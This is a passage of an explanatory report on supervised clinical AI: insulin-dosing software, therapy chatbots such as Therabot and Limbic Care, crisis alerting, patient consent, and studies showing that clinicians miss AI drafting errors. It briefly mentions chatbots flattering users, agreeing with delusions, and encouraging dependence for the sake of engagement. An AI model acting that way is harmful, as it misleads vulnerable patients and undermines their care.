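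The clearance lets the company make some changes without applying again. It can alter the default glucose goal, the number of readings the software averages, and the highest dose a clinician can configure. It can also add insulins, languages, ways of entering data, and features such as carbohydrate counting. Every change must pass all the planned tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Some of these changes could affect treatment, so clinicians would need to read the change notices the company must post in the portal.

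None of the permitted changes concerns replacing one language model with another. That isn't surprising, because the decision summary never mentions a language model.

### The dispute over the "first" cleared language model

When UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June, it called the product the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". But later that year, a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

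Most trade reports accepted the company's account. Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* and McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* put the claim in their headlines, although both law firms attributed it to the company in the text. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) also accepted it. Innolitics wrote "Confirmed" in its headline but acknowledged that the company might have been announcing a different, newer clearance. These reports drew heavily on the company's announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence for the claim.

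Innolitics cites some better evidence. In 2024, Healthcare IT News reported that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. One of UpDoc's patents describes a language model that collects information for a separate dosing algorithm.

Both sides may be right. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) reserves the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's patients can type in their readings or send them from a meter, and a fixed rule calculates the dose, so the FDA may not consider the language model integral. The agency hasn't given this explanation publicly, and the cleared version may instead have used simpler software.

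The FDA's list of AI devices doesn't settle the matter, because the agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and could easily miss a device whose summary has none. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices that use language models.

Most likely, a language model talks to UpDoc's patients, and the FDA cleared a dose calculator with a chat window. The clearance can reassure a prescriber about the dosing rule, but it is much weaker evidence about how the chatbot answers other questions, such as whether it's safe to drink beer.

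### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's founders had already tested the general approach at Stanford University. Between March 2021 and December 2022, Nayak and colleagues randomly assigned 39 adults with type 2 diabetes to ordinary care or to a voice program on an Amazon smart speaker. The results cover only the 32 who completed enrolment, 16 in each group. The patient's clinician chose the starting insulin dose, the glucose goal and the rule for adjusting the dose. Each day the patient spent about two minutes reporting glucose and insulin use, and the program replied with a dose.

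| Result after eight weeks | Voice program (16 patients) | Ordinary care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached their glucose goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Share of insulin doses taken, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The program cut the dose in response to each of the 11 low readings among its patients. Clinicians had to revise the settings for only 4 of the 16 patients, once each, while the program made well over 100 adjustments by itself. Patients in the two groups saw diabetes clinicians equally often, so the extra adjustments didn't come from extra appointments.

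The trial was small, so the true difference in the share of patients reaching their goal could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 91 percentage points. Most of the data came from the patients. Glucose got worse on average in the ordinary care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but with only 16 patients using the program, the upper 95% limit on that risk is about 17%.

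The comparison also can't show that conversation helped. The program adjusted doses nearly five times as often as ordinary care did, so a nurse who phoned every few days and applied the same rule might have done just as well. Even then, there would be a good argument for the software, since few clinics have a nurse with time to make those calls.

The trial did not test UpDoc's current platform. The program in the trial ran on Alexa with fixed titration rules, and DHInsights reports that the founders started the company three months after the trial ended. Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive, makes the same distinction in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*. Oxeon, an UpDoc investor, goes too far in *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?* when it describes the platform as "validated" by the trial.

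UpDoc is starting to treat patients at Stanford Health Care, Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians are still double-checking the system, so these hospitals have a human check in addition to the preset limits. The company doesn't seem to have published any results from them. A report on how often doses reached the preset maximum, how often the app locked and how many patients had severe low blood sugar would be more useful than another small trial.

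MODI, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, needs even less from the prescriber. It adjusts insulin injections for type 2 diabetes using data from a continuous glucose sensor. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, reports that clinicians don't have to set dosing limits in advance or approve each change. A doctor who prescribes MODI is therefore trusting the company's algorithm in a way that UpDoc's prescribers don't have to.

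More adaptive software isn't always better. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, describes a type 1 diabetes trial of a calculator that learned from each patient's past doses. It controlled glucose no better than an ordinary calculator, and patients accepted fewer of its recommendations (79% versus 94%), possibly because they trusted it less.

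### Follow-up by fixed questions

Software can also follow up with patients without changing their treatment. Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, has used text chats to check on people with heart failure or diabetes, women at high risk after giving birth, and patients recovering from surgery. AAMC's *How AI is helping doctors communicate with patients*, an article from the early years of language model chatbots, describes a typical exchange. The chatbot asks a heart failure patient what he weighs and whether he is short of breath. If he is, it asks how far he can walk before he gets short of breath. Patients click on an answer or fill one in.

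Depending on the answers, the chatbot can make an appointment or alert a clinician to call. The clinician then decides on treatment. This limit is tighter than UpDoc's, and a wrong answer from the patient does less harm because no dose changes automatically. But the service needs enough staff to answer its alerts, while UpDoc can handle many ordinary dose changes on its own.

Northwell also found that patients could have too much follow-up. Some complained about long chats that repeated the same questions on consecutive days, and dropped out. The hospital shortened the chats and changed how often it sent them. A rule that depends on daily answers fails when the patient stops answering, so missing answers should also trigger a call.

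### Which treatments fit into rules

Long-acting insulin suits this approach unusually well because a cheap home test shows within days whether the dose is right, and the doctor can change the dose in small steps. Even so, UpDoc isn't for people with type 1 diabetes.

High blood pressure is a good candidate for this approach because patients can measure it at home, although some of the drugs also require blood tests. Heart failure is harder because a water tablet can bring down a patient's weight within a day or two but can also upset their potassium level or strain their kidneys, which bathroom scales can't detect. Oxeon warns that software without the full medical record would miss kidney problems and drug interactions. A US government health research agency has awarded UpDoc up to $9.2 million to build an autonomous heart failure agent, according to Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc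 Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*.

This approach could also suit some psychiatric drug treatment. A psychiatrist might set a rule for raising an antidepressant dose if a patient's PHQ-9 score stays high after several weeks. The score changes slowly and depends on how honestly the patient answers, so the rule would need wider safety margins than one for insulin.

Talking therapy is much harder to reduce to rules. A depression score can show that the patient is getting worse, but not which of the chatbot's 400 sentences to change. The right sentence also depends on facts that a form doesn't capture. "Try facing what you're afraid of" is good advice for a woman who avoids lifts, but terrible advice for one who is afraid of her husband. A rule could ban or allow the sentence, but somebody would still have to work out which situation the patient is in.

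Scripts like those of the older chatbots work for teaching a breathing exercise or scheduling a walk, but they do little for patients whose problems don't match the script.

A prescriber can still set useful limits on a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies, as the teacher's psychiatrist did when he ruled out talk of medication. The prescriber could also have the software send an alert if the patient's PHQ-9 score rises by five points. These limits don't determine what the chatbot says within a permitted topic. Steptoe argues that UpDoc got through FDA review by keeping the language model out of the decisions, and expects later companies to let the model make more of them. A therapy chatbot can't separate conversation from treatment decisions in this way, because its conversation is the treatment.

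## AI companions between therapy appointments

Nobody can write rules for a whole therapy conversation, so some services leave the therapy to a human and give the patient a chatbot to use between appointments. A patient who has one hour of therapy a week spends the other 167 hours without her therapist. Much of the work of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) has to be done in those hours, because the patient must test her frightening thoughts in daily life after the therapist explains how. Patients usually take worksheets home, but many of the worksheets come back half finished.

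A chatbot can turn a therapy worksheet into a conversation and keep talking with the patient afterwards. Because it talks to the same patient week after week, it is also partly an AI companion, and some patients become attached to it.

### What the patient does and what the therapist sees

Limbic describes its app Limbic Care as a "clinical AI companion". A practice sets the app up, and the therapist can choose or edit the activities for each patient. For a man who has panic attacks in supermarkets, the therapist might assign an exercise in which he predicts what will happen in the queue, goes shopping, and compares the prediction with the result. The chatbot would take him through the exercise question by question. Another feature, Let's Chat, lets patients talk about anything at any hour.

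Michael Heinz, the Dartmouth psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial with Jacobson, told Valley News (2026) that a chatbot could accompany a patient during exposure exercises, in which people gradually face what they fear.

Grow Therapy, an American therapy company, offers its clients a chatbot called coach. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, reports that clients use coach to practise skills and collect topics for their next session. Therapists can read their clients' chats and decide whether each client should have access to coach. Nearly 80,000 clients used it in its first five months. The company also reports that clients' language suggests most of them feel better by the end of a chat, but people often say thank you simply to end a conversation, and Grow doesn't treat this as clinical proof.

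Services differ in how much of the conversation reaches the therapist.

| What the therapist receives | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | Seeing the patient's exact words and the chatbot's mistakes | It takes a long time to read, and the patient may hold back |
| A summary written by AI | Preparing for the next session in a minute or two | The summary may leave out the sentence that mattered |
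| Alerts only | Responding quickly to danger | The therapist learns nothing about harm that never sets off an alert |

Summaries save busy therapists time, but they can leave out what the therapist most needs to know. If a patient mentions on Wednesday that she has been counting her tablets, and then writes forty messages about her sister, a summary that reads "discussed family conflict" would be accurate but omit the tablets. Horvitz, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection, describes chatbots that flag excerpts for the therapist as well as ones that write summaries. Excerpts with a link to the surrounding conversation are probably the best compromise, since the therapist sees the patient's own words and can check the context. Horvitz also suggests that such a chatbot could fill in while a therapist is on holiday, but there may be nobody reading the excerpts during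 that time.

### The Therabot trial

The Therabot trial is the best-known test of a therapy chatbot that generates its own responses. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

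Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside commentary, counts 142 people with depression, 116 with anxiety and 89 at high risk of an eating disorder. As *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, the high-risk group had no diagnosed eating disorder, so the result is more relevant to prevention than to treating anorexia or bulimia. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) incorrectly describes this group as diagnosed.

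| Average change in PHQ-9 depression score | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 |
| After eight weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 |

At eight weeks, the difference in depression symptoms between people who used Therabot and those on the waiting list was about 3.7 points. That is a useful benefit, although a fall of five points is the usual standard for a change that matters to an individual patient. Dartmouth's announcement led with the 51% average fall in symptoms among Therabot users, but the table shows that people on the waiting list improved more than half as much without it.

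Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot. The Mental Elf reports the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. At four weeks, they were 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns, which researchers usually call large. By eight weeks, the effect on weight concerns had shrunk to 0.63.

Jacobson compared the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial can't support that because no group in it saw a therapist, so the comparison depends on studies of other patients. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot. About 60% had a degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy study are probably keener on AI than most patients. But only seven people withdrew, so dropouts can't explain much of the result.

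About 95% of people offered Therabot tried it, and on average they sent 260 messages on 24 days and spent about six hours with it. Use varied widely, with one participant sending a single message and another sending 1,557. Users often started conversations themselves, and Dartmouth reports that use sometimes rose in the middle of the night.

Staff read all of those messages after Therabot had replied, though Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that this review happened in near real time. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They contacted participants another 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, for example when it gave medical advice.

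Roughly 100 users sent 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, which is a low rate for a chatbot of its time. The rate per patient is more concerning, because staff had to act 28 times for 106 people in eight weeks. At that rate, a therapist with 40 patients using Therabot would have to step in 10 or 11 times over the same period, though a few participants may have accounted for many of the 28 interventions.

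The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team monitoring it. Some of the benefit may have come from the staff's phone calls, or from participants knowing that staff were there. We also can't tell how many of the 15 safety concerns would have led to harm if staff had read the messages a week later. A clinic that offered Therabot but reviewed transcripts monthly would be providing care that the trial didn't test.

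About three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about using a chatbot alongside a therapist. More may come soon, as Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start in July. Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use, so they now have a financial interest in the results. As of August 2026, patients could get Therabot only by joining a study, and Heinz couldn't say when or whether that would change.

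### Does a chatbot add anything to human therapy?

The closest evidence comes from *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), which followed 244 patients having online group CBT in five National Health Service (NHS) services in England. Clinicians offered everyone the chatbot Limbic Care at the first session. The 150 patients who accepted did their exercises with it, and the other 94 used ordinary worksheets.

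The dropout rate among the app's users was 23 percentage points lower, and they attended about two more sessions. Their rate of "reliable recovery" was 21 points higher, meaning more of them both improved by a clear margin and finished below the threshold for a clinical case.

But the patients chose whether to use the app. Those who downloaded it to do their therapy homework would probably have done the homework anyway, and those who gave up after the first session had little time to download it. The researchers, most of whom worked for Limbic, adjusted for differences in symptoms, gender and sexual orientation, but they couldn't adjust for motivation. They also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app recovered more often. However, patients who give up on therapy also stop opening the app, so we would expect this pattern even if the app did nothing.

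Interest faded quickly, too. In the first week 79% of the app group worked on the material, and by the sixth only 19% did.

Limbic's researchers have since run a randomised trial with 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression but weren't seeing a therapist. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave participants either Limbic Care or a digital workbook containing the same course. People who said they were at risk of harming themselves couldn't join.

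| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Digital workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average number of times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 (depression) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Average fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| People reporting any adverse event | 37% | 38% |

People used the chatbot for nearly four times as long, but it made no detectable difference to their symptoms. Those who used its guided sessions, which are structured like a CBT appointment, did somewhat better on anxiety, but again they had chosen to use them, so the sessions may not have caused the improvement.

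This result should make therapists wary of any product whose main evidence is engagement. It doesn't prove that chatbots are useless between appointments. An hour over six weeks is a small dose, and the extra practice might help patients improve if their therapist asked how the exercises went. Limbic could test this by randomly assigning patients who are already in therapy to the app or to worksheets. The NHS services in the earlier study would have been a good place to do it.

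Another trial, reported in ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), compared a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list among distressed university students. After 12 weeks, students using the AI had less anxiety than those in group therapy. Group therapy for students differs greatly from individual treatment for severe depression, but in mild cases the human part of combined care may add less than therapists expect.

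Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the FDA's advisers that self-guided tools generally saved money overall, while "blended" services that combine software with human care raised spending. A blended service may still be worth buying, but only if it works better than a self-guided tool.

### Attachment and dependence

Patients tend to do better when they have a stronger therapeutic alliance, meaning trust and cooperation, with their therapist. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Jacobson said his team hadn't expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

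A stronger alliance with the AI could help treatment. In the student trial, people who felt a stronger alliance used the AI more, and their symptoms improved more through that extra use. Improvement may also strengthen the alliance, because people who are getting better tend to think well of whatever they have been using.

According to the FDA's minutes, Jacobson believes a mental health tool should expect users to bond with it and should direct that bond towards treatment instead of companionship. Suppose a lonely man writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands him. A chatbot built for treatment might thank him for saying so and ask whom he could ring at the weekend, while one built for companionship might tell him that it will always be there. He would probably prefer the second answer, so a company that measures success by time spent in the app has a reason to provide it.

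Therabot has a deliberately cartoonish face and tells users who ask that it isn't a human therapist. Maddox, of the FDA's committee, doubted that reminders would be enough. He seems right, since people miss characters in novels even though they know those characters don't exist.

Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the same meeting that some of his patients had formed parasocial relationships with AI tools, meaning one-sided attachments like a fan's to a celebrity. These patients had intended to see more people, and the attachments undermined those plans. A few cases from one psychiatrist aren't enough to estimate how common this is. A symptom score might miss this harm, since a patient can report feeling less lonely on a questionnaire while seeing fewer people.

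Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience who is not involved in Therabot, worries about chatbots being available at all hours. He told Valley News that he is available to his patients for emergencies but deliberately not for questions, because he thinks constant access can create dependency. Many treatments involve learning to get through a bad evening alone, and a chatbot that answers at once could deprive patients of that practice.

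There is some evidence against the concern that users will become dependent on chatbots. In McFadyen and colleagues' trial, willingness to try human therapy rose over six weeks, as much in the chatbot group as in the workbook group. One user in the earlier Limbic study felt more able to talk to a doctor and a partner about low mood after talking to the chatbot. But ten minutes of use a week is too little to tell us much about dependence.

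In a larger experiment with the general public, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more.

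Reviews haven't established how likely chatbots are to harm patients. *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of language model chatbots. The review lists 22 types of harm but describes the conceptual work on them as speculative, and it couldn't establish how often users encounter problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A therapist can honestly tell a patient that some people become dependent on chatbots, but not how likely this is to happen to her.

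New York State has taken a different approach with ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot meant to keep older people company. The state's Office for the Aging began supplying the robots in 2022. Caseworkers at local ageing offices suggest isolated clients, who don't need a diagnosis or prescription. Caseworkers are well placed to know who lives alone or whose family has moved away, but it isn't their job to judge whether a client's withdrawal is loneliness, depression or early dementia. Clients with depression or dementia also need a clinician.

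In 2023 the office announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ's users. That figure can show that people who kept the robot liked it and felt it helped, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the robot. Caseworkers choose people who are especially lonely at the time, and some of those people would have felt better a few months later anyway. The visits to install the robot also provide company. Becker's patients give us reason to ask whether users now see more people or fewer, which a survey of satisfied users can't measure.

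### When to stop the companion

The FDA's committee wanted developers to track patterns of use and possible overuse. A supervising clinician could look at total time spent chatting, how much of it is late at night, missed appointments, and whether the patient still does the exercises or only chats. None of these means much alone. For example, three hours in one evening would worry most therapists, unless the patient had just been to a funeral. The clinician would learn more from whether the patient is doing more or less outside the chat than before.

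In a hypothetical case, the treatment plan for a 60-year-old widower with depression is to join a walking group. For three weeks he spends 15 minutes a day with a chatbot, rehearsing what he will say to strangers, and in the fourth week he goes to the group. By the sixth week he is talking to the chatbot for 90 minutes every night and has skipped two walks because he was tired. The chatbot has begun to replace the group it was supposed to help him join. His therapist would miss this by looking only at his PHQ-9 score, which has improved from 14 to 9, but would find it by also checking the usage figures and asking about the walks.

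The clinician needn't take the chatbot away immediately. She could switch off open conversation, keep the exercises, and agree with the patient that the chatbot will go if he hasn't returned to the group within two weeks. A clinician should stop the chatbot at once if a patient shows signs of psychosis or mania, or if the chatbot has been agreeing with a delusion. The clinician should then speak to the patient the same day, since he can immediately open another chatbot.

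Ending a patient's use of a chatbot takes planning even when it has gone well. Heinz said some Therabot users were disappointed when the trial ended, and his team now builds a formal hand-off into each study. He also pointed out that over-dependence happens in human therapy. Therapists deal with it by telling patients well in advance when the last session will be and discussing what stopping will be like, and chatbot users could be prepared the same way. A shorter daily allowance in the final weeks would probably also help.

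### From a worrying message to a phone call

When a patient tells an AI companion at 1.40 on a Sunday morning that her children would be better off without her, several things have to go right before anybody helps her.

The software has to detect suicide risk even when a patient doesn't use the word suicide. A keyword search might miss a message about feeling like a burden. Therabot used a classifier, a program trained to sort messages by risk. When it detected high-risk content, Therabot offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. This response is quick and costs the service almost nothing, but a patient who feels like a burden may not press the button.

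Next, an alert has to reach someone who is awake. Grow's coach pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the therapist. The white paper doesn't specify how soon the therapist must respond, or who responds when the therapist is asleep. Pausing the chat also cuts patients off just after they have taken the risk of saying something. It might be kinder to let the chatbot continue with a few approved safety messages until a person takes over.

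A clinician then has to judge the danger. She reads the messages around the alert and the patient's recent history, then phones the patient to ask whether they have a plan, have the means to carry it out, and are alone. If nobody answers, she tries again, then calls the emergency contact, and may ask an ambulance crew or the police to visit. For this to work, the service needs a current address and phone number, and the patient must have agreed at the start whom it may call. Someone also has to tell the patient's therapist in the morning.

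A weakness at any stage reduces the share of patients the service reaches. If the software catches 90% of messages from patients in danger, a clinician sees 90% of the alerts in time, and 70% of patients answer the phone, the service speaks to about 57% of those patients in time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7). Improving the software to 99% would raise that only to 62%, so getting more patients to answer the phone might help more.

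False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a service has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are at serious risk this week. Its software flags 90% of the patients at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity).

| | At serious risk (20) | Not at serious risk (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends an alert | 18 | 49 |
| Software sends no alert | 2 | 931 |

Staff receive 67 alerts, and 18 of them (27%) concern someone at serious risk. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

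sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of patients at serious risk. Here that is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%.

The service could set the software to be more cautious. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, it would find 19 of the 20 patients but send 98 false alerts. Finding one more patient would take 49 more phone calls, or about 12 hours of work if each call takes 15 minutes. That seems justified when a life is at stake, if staff have the time. If they don't, the extra calls delay the urgent ones. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned the FDA's committee that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts.

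Careful selection of patients makes each alert less likely to be real. If the service had excluded most high-risk people, so that only 5 of the 1,000 patients were in serious danger, the original settings would produce four or five true alerts and about 50 false ones. Only 8% of alerts would be real. Staff who had phoned a dozen safe patients in a row would find it hard to treat the next alert as urgent, even though it would be as likely to be real as the earlier ones.

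These figures also assume that the software assesses each patient once a week. If it assessed each message separately, a specificity of 95% would produce more than 1,600 false alerts a week, because 1,000 patients would send about 32,500 messages at the Therabot users' average rate. Reducing that to 49 would require a specificity of about 99.85%. A clinic should ask whether the accuracy a company quotes for its detector is per message or per patient.

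If alerts arrived evenly through the week, about 51 of the 67 would come when an office open from nine to five on weekdays was closed, and heavy use at night could raise that number. Keeping one clinician on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff, not counting holiday cover. Few small practices can afford that for a handful of real emergencies a week, but several could share an on-call team or pay a crisis service to take the alerts. The team would need access to the patient's notes, because otherwise it would know little about the patient beyond the sentence that triggered the alert.

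A service that can't arrange any of this could turn off open-ended chat overnight and keep the exercises available, with a crisis number on the screen. Some patients would then turn to ChatGPT when they feel worst, but turning off the chat is more honest than sending alerts to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday.

### Agreeing to be read

Jacobson thinks people felt comfortable with Therabot partly because a bot won't judge them. Under supervision, a clinician who might judge them can read what they write. A patient who has started drinking again, or who is angry with her therapist, has good reason not to tell the chatbot if her therapist will read the transcript.

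Participants in the Therabot trial each sent hundreds of messages while staff read everything, which suggests that being read doesn't stop people from writing. But the readers were researchers whom participants would never have to face in a session. A fairly inexpensive study could test the effect of a familiar reader. Researchers could tell one group of patients that their therapist sees full transcripts, another that the therapist sees summaries, and a third that the therapist sees only alerts. At the end, an independent interviewer would ask everyone in confidence what they had left out.

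Until someone does this, therapists could let low-risk patients choose how much to share. One patient might share everything, another might approve a summary before it goes to her therapist, and a third might keep open-ended conversations private unless the software detects danger. More privacy means relying more on that detection, so the third arrangement is a poor choice for someone who has recently had suicidal thoughts. A patient who later changes her mind about sharing should be able to keep her therapist, even if she has to give up the chatbot.

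Patients also have to consent to people other than their therapist reading their conversations, which few would guess happens. In the NHS study, Limbic's research team monitored conversations, and at Grow an internal clinical team reads random samples as well as flagged chats. Patients should also know whether the company trains its models on what they write. Heinz says his team has never used participants' conversations for training, and warns that removing names wouldn't be enough to hide their identities.

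Patients also need to know when someone reads their messages. If a woman believes her therapist sees her messages every night, she may write that she can't go on and then wait for him to call. A consent form that says only "your care team may review your conversations" would not correct her. A much safer form would say, "Your therapist reads your chats on Thursdays. Nobody reads them at night. If you are in danger, call this number, because the app may not detect it."

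## Whether supervisors notice errors, and how many patients they can supervise

Telling patients that a clinician reads their chats assumes that the clinician will notice problems and act on them. All four forms of supervision depend on this at some point. Even with preset limits, someone has to read the alerts and recognise when the limits are wrong.

To correct a chatbot's error, the clinician has to see the faulty reply, recognise the fault, and have the time to think about it and the authority to correct it. A 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen sets out much the same conditions, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Researchers have mostly tested whether clinicians recognise errors, and the results are not reassuring.

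### What reaches the supervisor

Clinicians can't correct a chatbot's errors if they don't see them. In the Boston trial of AMIE, some clinicians had no chance to read the transcript before the appointment. A supervisor who gets only an AI-written summary may also miss important parts of the conversation.

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe a test of AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. Two physicians, each paired with a researcher playing the patient, read out 11 scripts of real consultations while two scribes took notes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, most commonly omissions. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note, even though they had just taken part in the conversation. A supervisor reading a summary of a chatbot conversation she had not seen would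 find omissions much harder to spot.

A supervising clinician may also need to check who wrote the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, the model recognized this only 76% of the time. A reply about contraception could give excellent advice but go to the wrong person, and a clinician who checked only the medical content would miss the error.

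### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The best-known test of whether doctors recognise errors concerns messages that patients send through a clinic's website or app. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 of these a day, and many health systems now have a language model draft the replies. Patients are writing to a doctor rather than a chatbot, but the safeguard is that a doctor approves each draft before it is sent.

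Hospitals relied on human review from the start. When UC San Diego Health began using AI drafts, its messages told patients that software had generated the reply and a human had reviewed it, according to AAMC. An executive at UNC Health, another early adopter, said that a clinician "absolutely has to remain in the loop".

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well the review works. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and asked them to edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

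- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to convey how urgent the signs of a possible blood clot were
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days

On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. For each draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and that only five noticed that a draft had missed ketoacidosis.

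That draft shows why reviewing is harder than it looks. Everything in it could be true of stomach viruses, but it answered the wrong question. A doctor who reads such a fluent reply first is already thinking about stomach viruses. To catch the mistake, she has to go back to the patient's message and work out her own answer, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

Still, 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use, so a service can't rely on its supervisors' confidence as evidence that supervision works.

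The estimates are rough because only 20 physicians took part. When 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 41% to 85%. No real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made the physicians less careful. All of them worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

But supervisors could be worse at noticing errors in ordinary practice than in the simulation. Biro and Ratwani point out that people monitor a system less well as it becomes more reliable. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, while a good chatbot today makes serious mistakes much less often.

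Supervised chatbots can become safer as they improve, even if doctors catch a smaller share of their errors. In an older Mass General Brigham study, 7% of GPT-4's draft messages would have been unsafe if sent unedited. If doctors missed two thirds of those, about 47 unsafe messages in every 1,000 would reach patients. If a newer model wrote five unsafe drafts per 1,000, only five would reach patients even if doctors missed them all. For this kind of error, improving the chatbot may do more for patients than making doctors more attentive.

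### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Training doctors to be sceptical of AI isn't enough by itself to ensure that they notice its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

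Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. Everyone had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

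Experience more clearly helps clinicians notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A service that assigns its most junior staff to read chatbot transcripts because the work seems routine is choosing the people most likely to accept the chatbot's mistakes.

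An AI's explanations may not help clinicians catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations in the form of marked-up images did not significantly protect them.

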